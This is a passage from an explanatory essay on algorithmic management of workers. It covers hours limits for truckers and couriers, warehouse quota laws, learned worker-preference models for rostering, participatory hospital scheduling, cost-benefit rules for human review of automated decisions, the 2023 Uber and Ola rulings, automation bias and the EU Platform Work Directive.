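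The likely reason is pay, since most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours, averaging 55 miles an hour, has to average 60 to go as far in 11. Drivers at small firms also lose working time at warehouses waiting for their trailers to be loaded, whereas drivers at large carriers can often leave one trailer and collect another.

*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an early account of the results in MHL News, reports that weekly crashes among owner-operators were 11.6% higher in 2018 than in the same months of 2017. That figure is a raw count, and more trucks on the road would also have raised it. After adjusting for freight volumes and the number of carriers, the researchers still found no improvement relative to the large firms.

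An analyst interviewed in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* objected that speeding violations had fallen across the industry. He credited fleet-tracking systems, which carriers often install with the logging devices and which show managers how fast their drivers go. He did not dispute the finding on crashes. Both accounts may be right, since an owner-operator has no manager to watch the speed data.

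The study tested stricter enforcement of a limit, so it doesn't show that driving hours should have no limit. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the regulator later revised the hours rules, in 2020, and found no significant difference in crash or death rates, but the pandemic and other changes may have hidden an effect. The trucking case does show that people may respond to a limit on one kind of risk by taking another if their pay still depends on output.

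### Rest breaks and red lights for Chinese couriers

Delivery apps can enforce a limit more directly than a roadside inspector can, by stopping new orders. Ele.me introduced rest measures nationwide in August 2024 (Lu, *Chinese Takeout Sites Meituan, Ele.me Step Up Efforts to Prevent Delivery Rider Fatigue*, 2024). Its app reminds couriers to rest and imposes a break after they work more than a set number of hours. Meituan was testing automatic log-offs that December but had not decided how many hours would trigger one, according to TechNode's *Meituan pilots policy to log off overworked delivery riders automatically* (2024).

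When one app logs a courier off, the courier can open another. Caixin Global's *China's food delivery giants to introduce mandatory rest breaks for riders* (2024) reports that a rider whose death that September caused a public outcry had worked for several platforms. If two apps each allow 10 hours, both can show full compliance for a courier who has worked 20. To prevent this, the platforms would have to share a count of each courier's hours, which would also give them more information about the people they manage.

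In October 2026, the Chinese government published draft national regulations that would guarantee rest periods and minimum pay for platform workers (Tang, *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers*, 2026). Officials estimate that more than 200 million people do such work (Global Times, *China seeks public comment for labor protection rules covering flexible workers*, 2026). Analysts in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) warn that financial pressure and the difficulty of enforcement could weaken the rules. Combining rest with minimum pay is sensible, because a courier who loses a day's earnings by resting has a strong reason to work through another app instead.

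Suzhou tried to remove one reason for couriers to take risks. Since 31 July 2026, Meituan's delivery countdown there has paused whenever a courier stops at a red light. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that by 25 August, couriers' red-light violations had fallen by 27.5% and their accident rate by 12.4%. These results come from state media and cover less than four weeks, with no comparison city, so the drop in accidents in particular could be partly chance. Still, the approach fits what happened with the truckers, who had fewer legal hours but the same reason to hurry, whereas the pause in Suzhou weakened the couriers' reason to hurry.

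### Warehouse quota laws

California's AB 701, the first American state law on warehouse quotas, took effect in January 2022. It requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota and of the punishment for missing it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking their meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following health and safety law. Workers can also request records of their own speed. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

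AB 701 protects toilet breaks but does not set a maximum pace. Suppose a warehouse expects 300 picks an hour for nine hours, or 2,700 a shift, and a picker needs 20 minutes for trips to the toilet. The employer could comply by lowering the total to 2,600, or by keeping it at 2,700 and expecting about 312 picks an hour in the remaining time. The law allows the faster pace unless some other safety rule forbids it.

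The law also depends on what counts as a quota. In June 2024, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it has no fixed quotas. If the courts accepted that disciplining the slowest 5% each week is not a quota, the workers with the least predictable targets would have the weakest protection.

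Disclosure is still useful, since workers can hardly challenge a target they have never seen. But an employer can't add AB 701 to its pacing software as a constraint until someone translates the law's word "prevents" into a number of minutes and a number of picks, and the employer usually gets to do that first.

### Choosing what to count

Even a clear numerical limit can fail if it covers too long a period. A picker working at 350 items an hour would reach Elderwand's daily limit of 1,940 in about five and a half hours, and the system could then send her to a packing machine for the rest of the day. An hourly limit would prevent that pace, and a limit on all repetitive work would cover the packing. A team average can hide even more overwork, because one picker can far exceed the limit while the team appears to comply. If nine pickers handle 1,850 items each and one handles 2,700, the average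 is 1,935.

The strain of a given number of picks also depends on the weight of the items and on the picker. If the items weigh half a kilogram each, 1,940 picks mean lifting just under a tonne in a shift, but at three kilograms each the total is almost six tonnes. If the number of picks each person can safely make is spread evenly between 1,400 and 2,600, a cap of 1,940 would protect 55% of pickers, and protecting 90% would require a cap of 1,520.

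Personal limits would suit each picker better, but pickers may not want to disclose old injuries. The system could instead set a general cap and let anyone choose a lower one without giving a reason. This only works if choosing a lower cap doesn't reduce a picker's pay or score, since otherwise the people who most need a lower cap may be least able to afford one.

Finally, the system can limit only what it records. A scanner counts one pick whether the item was at the front of the shelf or behind six others, and the workers Cheon and Erickson interviewed said it missed some tasks completely. It also stops counting when the shift ends. At Gap, 49% of part-time staff had a second job, so a limit on one employer's hours covered only part of the working week for about half of them.

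## Learning what workers want and adding it to the objective

A hard limit does not rank the plans it permits. With a cap on weekend shifts, the depot's rostering program could still give a student five weekday mornings and a parent every Saturday the cap allows, even though both would gladly swap. To choose well among permitted rosters, the software needs an estimate of what each person wants. A learned preference model provides this estimate by calculating how much each feature of a schedule matters to people from the choices they make between schedules.

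### From choices to a score

The method has four steps:

1. Choose the features. For a schedule, these might be the total hours, whether it includes weekends, and whether the days stay the same from week to week.
2. Ask for choices. The worker sees two schedules at a time and picks the one she would rather have. The designers vary the features between pairs so that she has to give up one thing to get another.
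3. Fit the model. A program finds the weight for each feature that makes her actual answers as probable as possible.
4. Add the scores to the objective. The rostering program can now estimate how much she would like any schedule, including ones she has never seen.

The third step usually relies on a random-utility model. It assumes that her liking for a schedule is a weighted sum of its features plus a random part, which covers mood, distraction and everything the features miss. Under a common assumption about the random part, the probability that she prefers schedule A to schedule B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

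P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is A's score minus B's. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A is ahead by two points.

Suppose a picker's answers give a weekdays-only schedule a weight of 1.2 and four extra hours a weight of 0.5. Schedule A has 24 hours, all on weekdays. Schedule B has 28 hours and includes a Saturday. A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.5, so d is 0.7 and she picks A with a probability of 0.67. At these weights, free weekends are worth as much to her as 9.6 extra hours a week.

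The rostering program would then minimise

staffing cost − λ × (sum of the workers' scores)

where λ is the number of euros the firm will spend to raise someone's score by one point. If λ is €10, the program will pay up to €7 more to give this picker schedule A. Her answers can't tell the firm what λ should be. An employer could build an excellent model of what its staff want, set λ at ten cents, and change almost nothing.

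### The 2021 study of shift workers

In *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (2021), Lee, Nigam and colleagues proposed using such models to represent workers' wellbeing in management software. They knew of no earlier attempt to define worker wellbeing in a form a computer could use, but parts of the idea were older. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) describes a 2006 system that learned a scheduling objective from users' preferences and a 2009 method in which nurses bid for shifts in an auction.

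Lee and colleagues recruited 25 shift workers through Reddit and Facebook. Eleven worked in fast food, and the average wage was $14.07 an hour. Each worker used a web tool to build two models, one for their own schedule and one for fairness, while a researcher watched by video. To build the fairness model, the worker repeatedly chose which of two colleagues should get a shift, given facts such as how reliable each was and whether one had recently received fewer hours than requested. Workers made an average of 28 comparisons for the schedule model and 34 for the fairness model.

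The researchers then tested each model on answers they had left out when fitting it. The schedule models predicted 55.64% of these answers correctly on average, and the fairness models 84.04%.

Workers largely agreed about fairness. They put reliability first, then performance, and mostly gave seniority little weight. They disagreed far more about their own schedules, and almost every feature of a schedule mattered most to somebody. They also disagreed about tasks. Of the 18 people who worked as cashiers, six liked that task best and five liked it least. No single schedule or rotation of tasks would suit all of them, which is the best argument for asking people individually.

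### What 56% accuracy means for a scheduler

Random guessing between two rosters would be right 50% of the time. A scheduler that chooses with 56% accuracy makes 56 good choices and 44 bad ones in every hundred. If a good choice helps a worker as much as a bad one hurts her, the bad choices cancel 44 of the good ones, and the scheduler delivers about 12% of the benefit of a perfect model.

Although the models' average accuracy was 55.64%, some probably did worse than a coin flip. Lee and colleagues report the spread as 0.17%, but a single answer out of 28 changes a worker's accuracy by more than three percentage points, so they very likely mean 17 points. With a spread that wide, perhaps a third of the workers had models that were wrong more often than right.

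Low accuracy can also mean the choices were close. The picker in the example chooses the longer schedule a third of the time, so even a model with the right weights would predict only 67% of her answers to that question. But the shift workers' preferences also seem to have been too complicated for a weighted sum to express. A student might want as many hours as possible in the holidays and very few in exam weeks, and a model with one weight for hours would fit neither. Lee and colleagues suggest models that let one feature's importance depend on another.

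Optimisation makes the errors worse, because a program that picks the schedule with the best predicted score tends to pick one that the model overrates. This is Goodhart's law again, with the worker's predicted satisfaction as the metric. At this level of accuracy, it would be safer to show a worker the two or three best schedules and let her choose.

The fairness models predict much better, but their predictions aren't necessarily fair. Workers gave little weight to whether a colleague's availability was limited by constraints such as childcare or health, possibly because they were unfamiliar with that feature. A scheduler that followed these models would give an extra shift to the more reliable colleague, who may be more reliable only because they have no children to pick up.

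Many workers still found the exercise useful. After seeing both sets of weights, 15 of the 25 chose the learned schedule model over the importance ratings they had given at the start. They paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to the accuracy figure. One woman first rated total hours as very important, but the model ranked them second to last and ranked working only on weekdays first. She agreed with that ranking and planned to tell her manager. Another worker said that in her current job, her schedule is usually just handed to her.

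These benefits came from being asked and having to think about trade-offs, so they don't depend on the model's accuracy. A manager could provide much of the same benefit by asking similar questions on paper. The study can't show whether the models improve anyone's working life, because nobody worked a roster based on them.

### Rosters that staff help to write

Hospitals have used staff preferences in rostering for years, mostly without trying to predict them. In *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025), each request specifies a nurse, a date, a shift, and whether the shift is wanted or unwanted. A program now drafts the rosters that head nurses used to write by hand. A head nurse reviews the drafts and points out anything unacceptable or unnatural, and the developers revise the rules. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer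 Programming* (2025) lets doctors state preferences about single duties, whole weeks and weekends, and mark a particular duty as impossible.

This approach takes more of the staff's time, since they have to make new requests for each roster, but the software has to infer less. There is some evidence that asking workers what they want works better than inferring it. In online piecework, *Eliciting Worker Preference for Task Completion* (2018) compared models that inferred workers' preferences from behaviour with models that also used workers' rankings of the factors behind the largest errors. The models that used rankings predicted much more accurately which tasks people would complete.

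The largest field studies come from Finnish public hospitals, where staff on some wards enter their own shifts into shared software. They follow ward rules, such as a minimum number of nights, and a head nurse approves the roster. *The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being* (Shiri, Karhula and colleagues, 2021) compared 881 users with 1,144 employees whose head nurse wrote the roster. After two years, users were about a third as likely to report little control over their shifts. They were also 30% less likely to sleep six hours or less and 26% less likely to rate their ability to work as poor. Psychological distress, self-rated health and conflict between work and home did not differ significantly.

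Hospitals chose which wards got the software, so the researchers adjusted for 43 characteristics measured at the start. Some differences between the groups remained, including in how much control people already had. The result for control is too large for these differences to explain, but the results for sleep and ability to work are less certain.

In *The Time-Varying Effect of Participatory Shift Scheduling on Working Hour Characteristics*, Turunen, Karhula and colleagues (2022) followed about 16,500 hospital employees from 2015 to 2019, of whom 6,143 started using the scheduling software. Long working hours and weekend work increased among these users. Their short sickness absences also rose, by 0.2 days in the second year after the change and 0.8 days in the third, which the researchers regard as negligible. A second tool, which warns staff about schedules with too little recovery time,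 reduced the adverse effects. The people who used this second tool had volunteered to change their schedules, so they may already have cared more about rest.

People who gained control over their shifts used some of that control to work in ways that health researchers advise against. They may have had good reasons, such as bunching shifts together to get a longer break. But a system that gives people what they ask for can still expose them to more risk, so it needs hard limits on things like consecutive nights as much as any other system.

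### When a choice is poor evidence of welfare

**Need.** In *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers* (Zhang, Boltz and colleagues, 2022), 20 of 24 American gig drivers said they relied on the income to meet basic needs. One kept a pillow in his car so he could pull over and nap for an hour or two when he got too tired. A model fitted to his logged hours would represent him as loving long days. But his choice to work those hours, like the choice to accept a gig offer, shows only what he does given his bills.

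Asking workers to compare hypothetical schedules can remove part of this problem. If both schedules pay the same per week, the answer shows how someone feels about the hours themselves. But the scheduler still has to decide what to do about a driver who would prefer short days and can't afford them. The model can identify this conflict, but giving him fewer hours would make him poorer unless his rate of pay rose.

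People also adjust their wishes to what they think they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster called these adjusted wishes adaptive preferences, and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen used the same observation to argue against judging deprived people's welfare by how satisfied they say they are. A picker who has never had two days off in a row may give them little weight, and a model would then record that she doesn't need them.

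Lee and colleagues similarly noticed that many of their participants seemed to discover their preferences during the exercise, perhaps because their jobs had never given them a reason to form any. Pairwise comparisons can help by presenting schedules the worker has never been offered, but not if the employer lists only features it already provides. In IFOW's *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools?* (2024), the philosopher Charlotte Unruh gives the example of a worker who badly wants a certain shift pattern, but whose system only lets her state preferences about tasks.

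But anyone who dislikes a worker's answer can dismiss it as adapted. A manager might reject a picker's request for night shifts for that reason when she simply likes quiet aisles. It is better to let workers try the alternative. If she works steady weekdays for a month and still doesn't mind going back to nights, her original answer deserves more trust.

**Stale models.** The weights a system learns for a picker in June may be wrong by September, when her child starts school. Unruh borrows the phrase "fossilised preference models" for systems that rely on old data. Workers' preferences also depend on their colleagues'. In the nurse auction, bidding had to run over several rounds because each nurse's preferences changed with the others'. *MAPLE* (2026) builds such changes into a planning test for AI systems. In the test, individual nurses ask for days off, the weight on preferences rises by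 ten, and a hospital-wide reset later replaces all the old preferences.

Asking again is fairly cheap, because if each of the depot's 200 pickers answers 28 comparisons at ten seconds apiece, the total is under 16 hours of paid time. The firm could repeat the questions every quarter, delete the old answers and let workers adjust a weight whenever their lives change.

### Exaggeration and the mildest objector

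Once workers' answers affect their shifts, they have a reason to exaggerate. A picker who mildly dislikes Saturdays can always choose the schedule without one, and the model will record a strong aversion. The prototype that Unruh worked on at the Technical University of Munich limits this by giving each worker a fixed number of points to spread across categories such as travel, so nobody can claim that everything matters enormously. But a worker who wants the early shift and knows that nobody else does can get it without using any points, and put them all on free Saturdays. New staff would do worse because they don't know what is in demand.

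Honest answers create a different problem when the program adds them up. Suppose three pickers share 12 Sunday night shifts over a quarter. Ana and Ben each rate the burden of a Sunday night shift at two points, and Cleo rates it at one.

| Rule | Nights for Ana, Ben and Cleo | Points each loses | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total loss | 0, 0, 12 | 0, 0, 12 | 12 |
| Equal nights | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 8, 4 | 20 |
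| Equal loss | 3, 3, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 18 |

The first rule gives Cleo every Sunday night because she minds them least, and it would do so even if she minded them only slightly less than the others. Her twelfth Sunday would probably be worse than her first, which a model with a fixed weight per night doesn't account for. A model that did would spread the nights out a little.

All three managers Lee and colleagues interviewed would rather respect everyone's wishes equally than maximize total satisfaction, and all three suggested rotating whose preferences come first. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (2024) offers a way to build this into the objective. In its nurse-scheduling problem, it divides the lowest utility any nurse gets by the highest, so a score of 1 means that all nurses are equally well off. A firm has to pair this measure with a measure of overall welfare, because a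 roster that makes everyone equally miserable also scores 1.

Equal loss still gives Cleo twice as many Sundays as her colleagues, and it depends on comparing points between people, which the logistic model doesn't justify. The model gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently. Suppose a tired colleague has the same priorities as the picker in the first example but answers more erratically, so her weights are 0.6 and 0.25. She would also trade free weekends for 9.6 extra hours, but a program that adds raw scores would count her wishes half as much. The firm could rescale everyone's weights to the same total, but that assumes they all care equally about their schedules. For shifts that nearly everyone dislikes, an equal rotation with free swaps avoids the comparison and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate.

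### A map of the lowest acceptable terms

An employer can use the same model against the workers whose answers went into it. A gig platform, for example, could offer each driver the least she will accept. Suppose the depot adds weekly pay to the comparisons and learns that an extra €10 is worth 0.3 points to the picker who wants free weekends. She would then give up to €40 a week for a weekday schedule. If the depot gives her that schedule at the same pay, she is €40 a week better off by her own measure. The depot could instead offer it with €39 less pay, and she would still tend to accept, though she would gain only €1 a week.

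Leaving pay out of the questions doesn't fully protect a worker, because the firm knows her hourly wage and can roughly estimate the lowest pay she would accept from how she trades hours against weekends. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) suggests that the firm could then cut her pay towards that limit without lowering her morale. If this holds in ordinary jobs, the firm might not see the drop in effort that could otherwise have stopped it.

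A firm may sincerely promise to use the model only for rosters, but the promise is more credible if a union or outside body holds workers' answers and gives the employer only finished schedules, and if the contract forbids using preferences to set pay or choose whom to lay off. Otherwise, careful workers have good reason to hide how much they value their weekends, and the model will be less accurate for everyone.

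### What individual answers can't change

A picker can tell the system that she prefers Tuesdays to Saturdays, but her answers don't change how many people the depot employs, how fast the pods arrive or the value of λ. These are the same for everyone, so an individual can't choose them from a menu. CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, argues (2025) that worker representatives should help decide how criteria that matter to workers are weighed against cost and productivity. In the rostering formula, that would mean bargaining over λ.

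Bargaining alone could still overlook a minority like the 20 pickers with old injuries, so the two methods work better together. Representatives can negotiate the limits, the value of λ and the permitted uses of the data, and each worker can then say what she wants within those terms.

Zhang and colleagues' sessions with drivers show how much a menu can miss. Nineteen drivers first discussed pairs of ride requests, mostly in small groups, and described what harmed their wellbeing. Sixteen drivers, 11 of them from the first stage, then joined four design sessions. Researchers gave them five situations, such as a passenger's accusation or an invitation to a Quest, Uber's bonus for completing a set number of trips in a set time. The drivers worked in small groups to design platform features, outside apps or ways of sharing information among themselves.

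Much of the discussion was about Quests. Drivers can't change a Quest after choosing it, and someone who completes 98% of the trips gets no bonus, so they keep driving when exhausted. Drivers proposed bonuses that pay out in stages, the freedom to switch Quests, and a forecast of how long each one would take. One driver wanted to build his own Quest from airport trips, short rides or certain hours, with Uber setting the reward according to demand. Another suggested giving drivers who take a break priority for the next ride, so they would lose less by resting.

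If the researchers had only asked drivers to compare existing Quests, they might have learned who prefers 40 trips to 60, but not that drivers wanted to be paid for completing 39 out of 40. Ten of the 24 drivers were recruited through an advocacy organisation, and the study did not test their proposals on a platform. Some of the proposals have costs that a platform would resist or pass on, for instance by offering a smaller bonus in stages. Hsieh and colleagues later discussed such trade-offs in workshops where eight gig workers, seven regulators or advocates and five platform employees responded to storyboards of problems and ranked possible solutions.

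The OECD's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* comes closer to actual bargaining. In this laboratory experiment, Milanez worked with three German manufacturing firms and used a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could be changed to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members discussed the options and agreed on designs that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

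Aloisi and De Stefano cite this study as showing that consultation preserved productivity and improved job quality. This overstates the result, which rests on what the participants believed about a simulation. The participants' agreement is still some evidence, since managers had no obvious reason to approve a design they expected to lower output. The study itself calls for further research with more participants, sectors and countries.

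German firms are also a favourable place to try this because their works councils already have legal rights, but workers there can still have little influence. INCODING, a research project on algorithmic management, found that works councils at two German companies lacked the ability to analyse and shape the technology. *Between control and participation* (2024) describes a German logistics case in which knowledge became centralised and workers lost power, even though managers had not set out to create a surveillance regime.

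Aloisi and De Stefano argue for bargaining over a system's introduction and design, because workers who only hear about it shortly before installation have no real influence. According to a 2025 working paper from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, such talks achieve more where employers can't easily leave, workers have support for a collective voice, and unions include people in less secure jobs. At the depot, meeting the last condition would mean giving agency pickers a say in λ.

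## Passing hard cases to a human

Suppose a picker's rate at the depot falls by 40% in a fortnight, and the scoring software proposes ending her contract. She may have lost interest in the job, or she may have a torn shoulder or a scanner with a failing battery. A cap on picks doesn't help her, because she is far below it, and a model of which rosters she likes has no data on why she slowed down. Somebody has to ask her, so the software should pass the decision to a person.

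### The parts of an escalation rule

A firm can promise human review of difficult cases without settling which cases, which human or by when. A usable rule has six parts:

- A trigger that the software can check, such as any proposed dismissal or a sixth night shift in a row. The software can check only what it records, so pickers also need a way to start a review themselves.
- A named recipient, with a deputy for holidays. If cases go to a shared inbox, each manager can assume that another has dealt with them.
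- Information beyond the score. For the slow picker, this means her scan times, her scanner's repair history and her own explanation.
- Power to change the outcome, which a reviewer who can only add a comment to the file does not have.
- A deadline, so that the picker doesn't wait for weeks to learn whether she still has a job.
- A safe default that applies until somebody decides.

While a case waits for a human to review it, the right default depends on which mistake is harder to undo. A picker facing dismissal for being slow should keep working and earning, since an extra week's wages are a much smaller loss to the depot than a wrongful dismissal would be to her. If a gas alarm goes off in a cold store, work should stop while someone checks. A passenger's accusation of assault is harder, because either default could hurt someone. A platform might suspend the driver but keep paying him until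 it has heard both sides.

A language-model agent that is unsure whether it may act without being asked can use the same route. But it shouldn't be the only judge of what to escalate, since an agent that misjudges a case may also misjudge whether the case needs review.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reviews take time, so a firm can't escalate everything. A simple rule is to escalate when

p × h × r > c

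Here p is the chance that the decision will do serious harm, h is the cost of that harm, r is the chance that the reviewer corrects it, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose p is 0.02, h is €20,000 and c is €10, which pays for 15 minutes of a reviewer's time at €40 an hour. The expected harm is €400 per case. If the reviewer corrects half of the harmful decisions, a review prevents €200 of harm on average, far more than its €10 cost. If the reviewer corrects only one in a hundred, a review prevents €4 on average and isn't worth doing. Review breaks even when the reviewer corrects 2.5% of harmful decisions (r = 0.025).

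These sums include the harm to the worker. A firm that counted only the €400 cost of finding a replacement would put the review's benefit at €4, even with the good reviewer, and skip the review.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never make things worse. Let q be the chance that a reviewer overturns a sound decision, and k the cost of doing so, for instance by reinstating a driver who really was committing fraud. A review is then worthwhile when

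p × h × r − (1 − p) × q × k > c

If q is 0.1 and k is €1,000, mistaken reversals cost €98 per review. A reviewer who corrects half of the harmful decisions prevents an average of €200 of harm per review, so the review is still worthwhile. If the reviewer corrects only a tenth of them, the harm prevented falls to €40, and the firm would do better without the review.

Harm that builds up through many small decisions never triggers the rule. Suppose each time the depot's software shortens the gap between two picks, it adds one chance in ten million of a €20,000 injury. The expected harm is a fifth of a cent, so no single decision justifies a review. But 2,400 such decisions a shift, over 220 shifts, add up to €1,056 a year for each picker, or €88 a month. If a monthly review could prevent half of that, it would be worth more than four times its cost. The rule therefore has to keep a running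 total of the expected harm from changes in pace and use that total to trigger a review.

### Two hundred cases a day

Suppose a firm has 10,000 workers and its software flags 2% of them each day. That makes 200 cases, or 50 hours of review at 15 minutes each. A single reviewer working eight hours would have 2.4 minutes per case, which is barely enough time to open the file and too little to phone anyone.

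If 2% of these cases involve serious harm, that is an average of four seriously harmful cases a day. The table is based on the assumption that 15-minute reviews correct half of the harmful decisions they cover and 2.4-minute reviews correct 1%.

| Plan | Cases reviewed | Harm prevented per day | Reviewers' pay per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reviewers, 15 minutes per case | 200 | €40,000 | €2,000 |
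| One reviewer, 2.4 minutes per case | 200 | €800 | €320 |
| One reviewer, 15 minutes each for random cases | 32 | €6,400 | €320 |
| One reviewer, 15 minutes each for the riskiest cases | 32 | €20,000 | €320 |

The last row assumes that the 32 riskiest cases include half of the serious ones, and the first row counts only the 50 hours of review. On these assumptions, reviewing 32 random cases properly prevents eight times as much harm as rushing through all 200. But the firm that rushes can make the better-sounding claim that a human reviewed every case.

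Reviewing only some cases also leaves 168 people a day without a review, and what happens to them depends on the default. If the software's decision goes ahead, a backlog costs the firm nothing. If nothing happens to a worker until a human has looked at the case, the firm has a reason to hire enough reviewers. Six would not be enough, because they could do only 48 hours of work a day, leaving eight cases over each day and 160 waiting after four working weeks.

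A firm can also reduce the number of cases by fixing the causes that reviewers find. If faulty scanners turn out to cause 80 of the 200 daily alarms, replacing them saves 20 hours of review a day and spares 80 people from having to explain themselves.

### The 2023 Uber and Ola rulings

All of this depends on r, which firms rarely measure. Courts sometimes have to examine it, because European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company may avoid that rule by pointing to a human reviewer, so it has a reason to appoint one even if the reviewer does nothing.

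On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers, three based in the UK and one in Portugal. The other two, one against each company, concerned access to data, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions*.

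Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the deactivations. The barrister Jacob Turner (2023) reports that the court found the reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act" and overturned the lower court on this point. TaxiPoint adds that staff made the decisions remotely at an Uber office in Krakow, that the drivers had no chance to be heard, and that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. Of the elements listed above, Uber's process had a trigger and a recipient but lacked the drivers' side of the story.

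One published summary, WageIndicator's *April 2023*, conflicts with this. It reports that an Uber case from the same day involved meaningful human intervention throughout, and describes a risk team that made a final decision after talking with the driver. The summary may be repeating the lower court's view. The later penalty fits the other accounts better. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day.

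The court also treated ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions, so drivers could ask for the logic behind them. According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms and did not let the companies cite trade secrets to withhold relevant information. This helps reviewers as well as drivers, because a driver who knows that the software flagged him for faking trips can produce evidence about those trips.

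### How well people check machines

The rulings concern a handful of drivers and can't show how often reviewers catch mistakes. Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it, for decades. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, discussed in the SmarterArticles blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, as they would for a depot manager who approves rosters while answering the phone. This was true of experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

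In a 2023 experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%. These figures are a rough guide to r for careful professionals who can examine the evidence themselves. A manager who sees only a productivity score has no such evidence to examine and may do worse.

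The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment closer to personnel work. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations, and they were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. They had no obvious way to detect the discrimination from single cases. A reviewer at the depot would have the same trouble noticing that the software scores older pickers too harshly, since each low score might look reasonable on its own.

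In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty tools seem acceptable because a human appears to be in charge. He proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then open both to public scrutiny. The depot could likewise test what its reviewers catch before it relies on them.

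The legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, asks whether a right to a human decision should exist at all, especially where systems weigh very many factors. A human who can't follow the calculation may add nothing to it. But *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management*, from Tech Policy Press, argues that a person can soften the cruelty when an algorithm wrongly labels a worker a bad actor. The argument for a human is strongest when the missing fact is outside the data, as with the picker's shoulder, and much weaker when the reviewer has the same numbers as the software and less time.

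### Managers with the same target as the software

Even an attentive reviewer may not want to overturn the result. Suppose the picker's shift manager gets a monthly bonus of €200 if her team reaches its target rate. Approving the slow picker's dismissal raises the team's average, and the manager loses nothing if the dismissal is a mistake, even though the picker loses €20,000.

Blame also gives managers a reason to approve what the software recommends. A manager who wrongly overrules it has made a visible mistake of her own. If she approves a bad dismissal, the mistake is harder to detect because the person who could have proved it wrong no longer works there, and she can say she followed the system. If the mistake is discovered, though, her name is on the approval. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs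 the blame for a failure of the whole system.

The option to override a system is therefore weak evidence that supervisors use it. According to SmarterArticles, a lawyer for Amazon wrote in 2018 that its system generated productivity warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". The company denied that it fired people automatically and pointed out that supervisors could override the process. Amazon fired about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in about 13 months at the Baltimore warehouse concerned, which had roughly 2,500. Supervisors may have saved many other workers' jobs, or hardly any.

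The depot could remove some of the pressure by leaving a worker out of the team's average while her case is open, or by sending dismissals to a manager at another site who has no stake in this site's target. It also has to be careful about scoring reviewers on cases closed per hour, because the quickest way to a good score will usually be to approve the software's decision. Like the pickers' metric, that score would leave out the welfare the reviewers are supposed to protect.

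### What EU law requires

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make any equally damaging decision. Platforms must have enough people to oversee their systems, with the training and authority to override them, and must protect those people from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This protection directly addresses the shift manager's problem, but a platform can still choose overseers who rarely object.

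A worker may ask for a review and must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the original decision. The correction deadline can therefore pass before the reply is due. A driver who asks for a review ten days after losing his account could get his reply on day 24, ten days after that deadline. The directive also doesn't require the platform to restore his account in the meantime, so a driver who earns £500 a week could lose £1,000 while waiting for a reply.

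The directive also covers harms that build up slowly and that case-by-case review misses. Platforms must assess the risk of accidents, ergonomic harm and psychological strain, and may not use their systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. Every two years they must evaluate the effect of automated decisions, with workers' representatives involved. But the health rules cover only platform workers with an employment relationship, while the rules on human decisions and review also cover the self-employed. A courier legally classed as self-employed can contest the loss of his account but can't use the health article to challenge delivery times that made him ride too fast.

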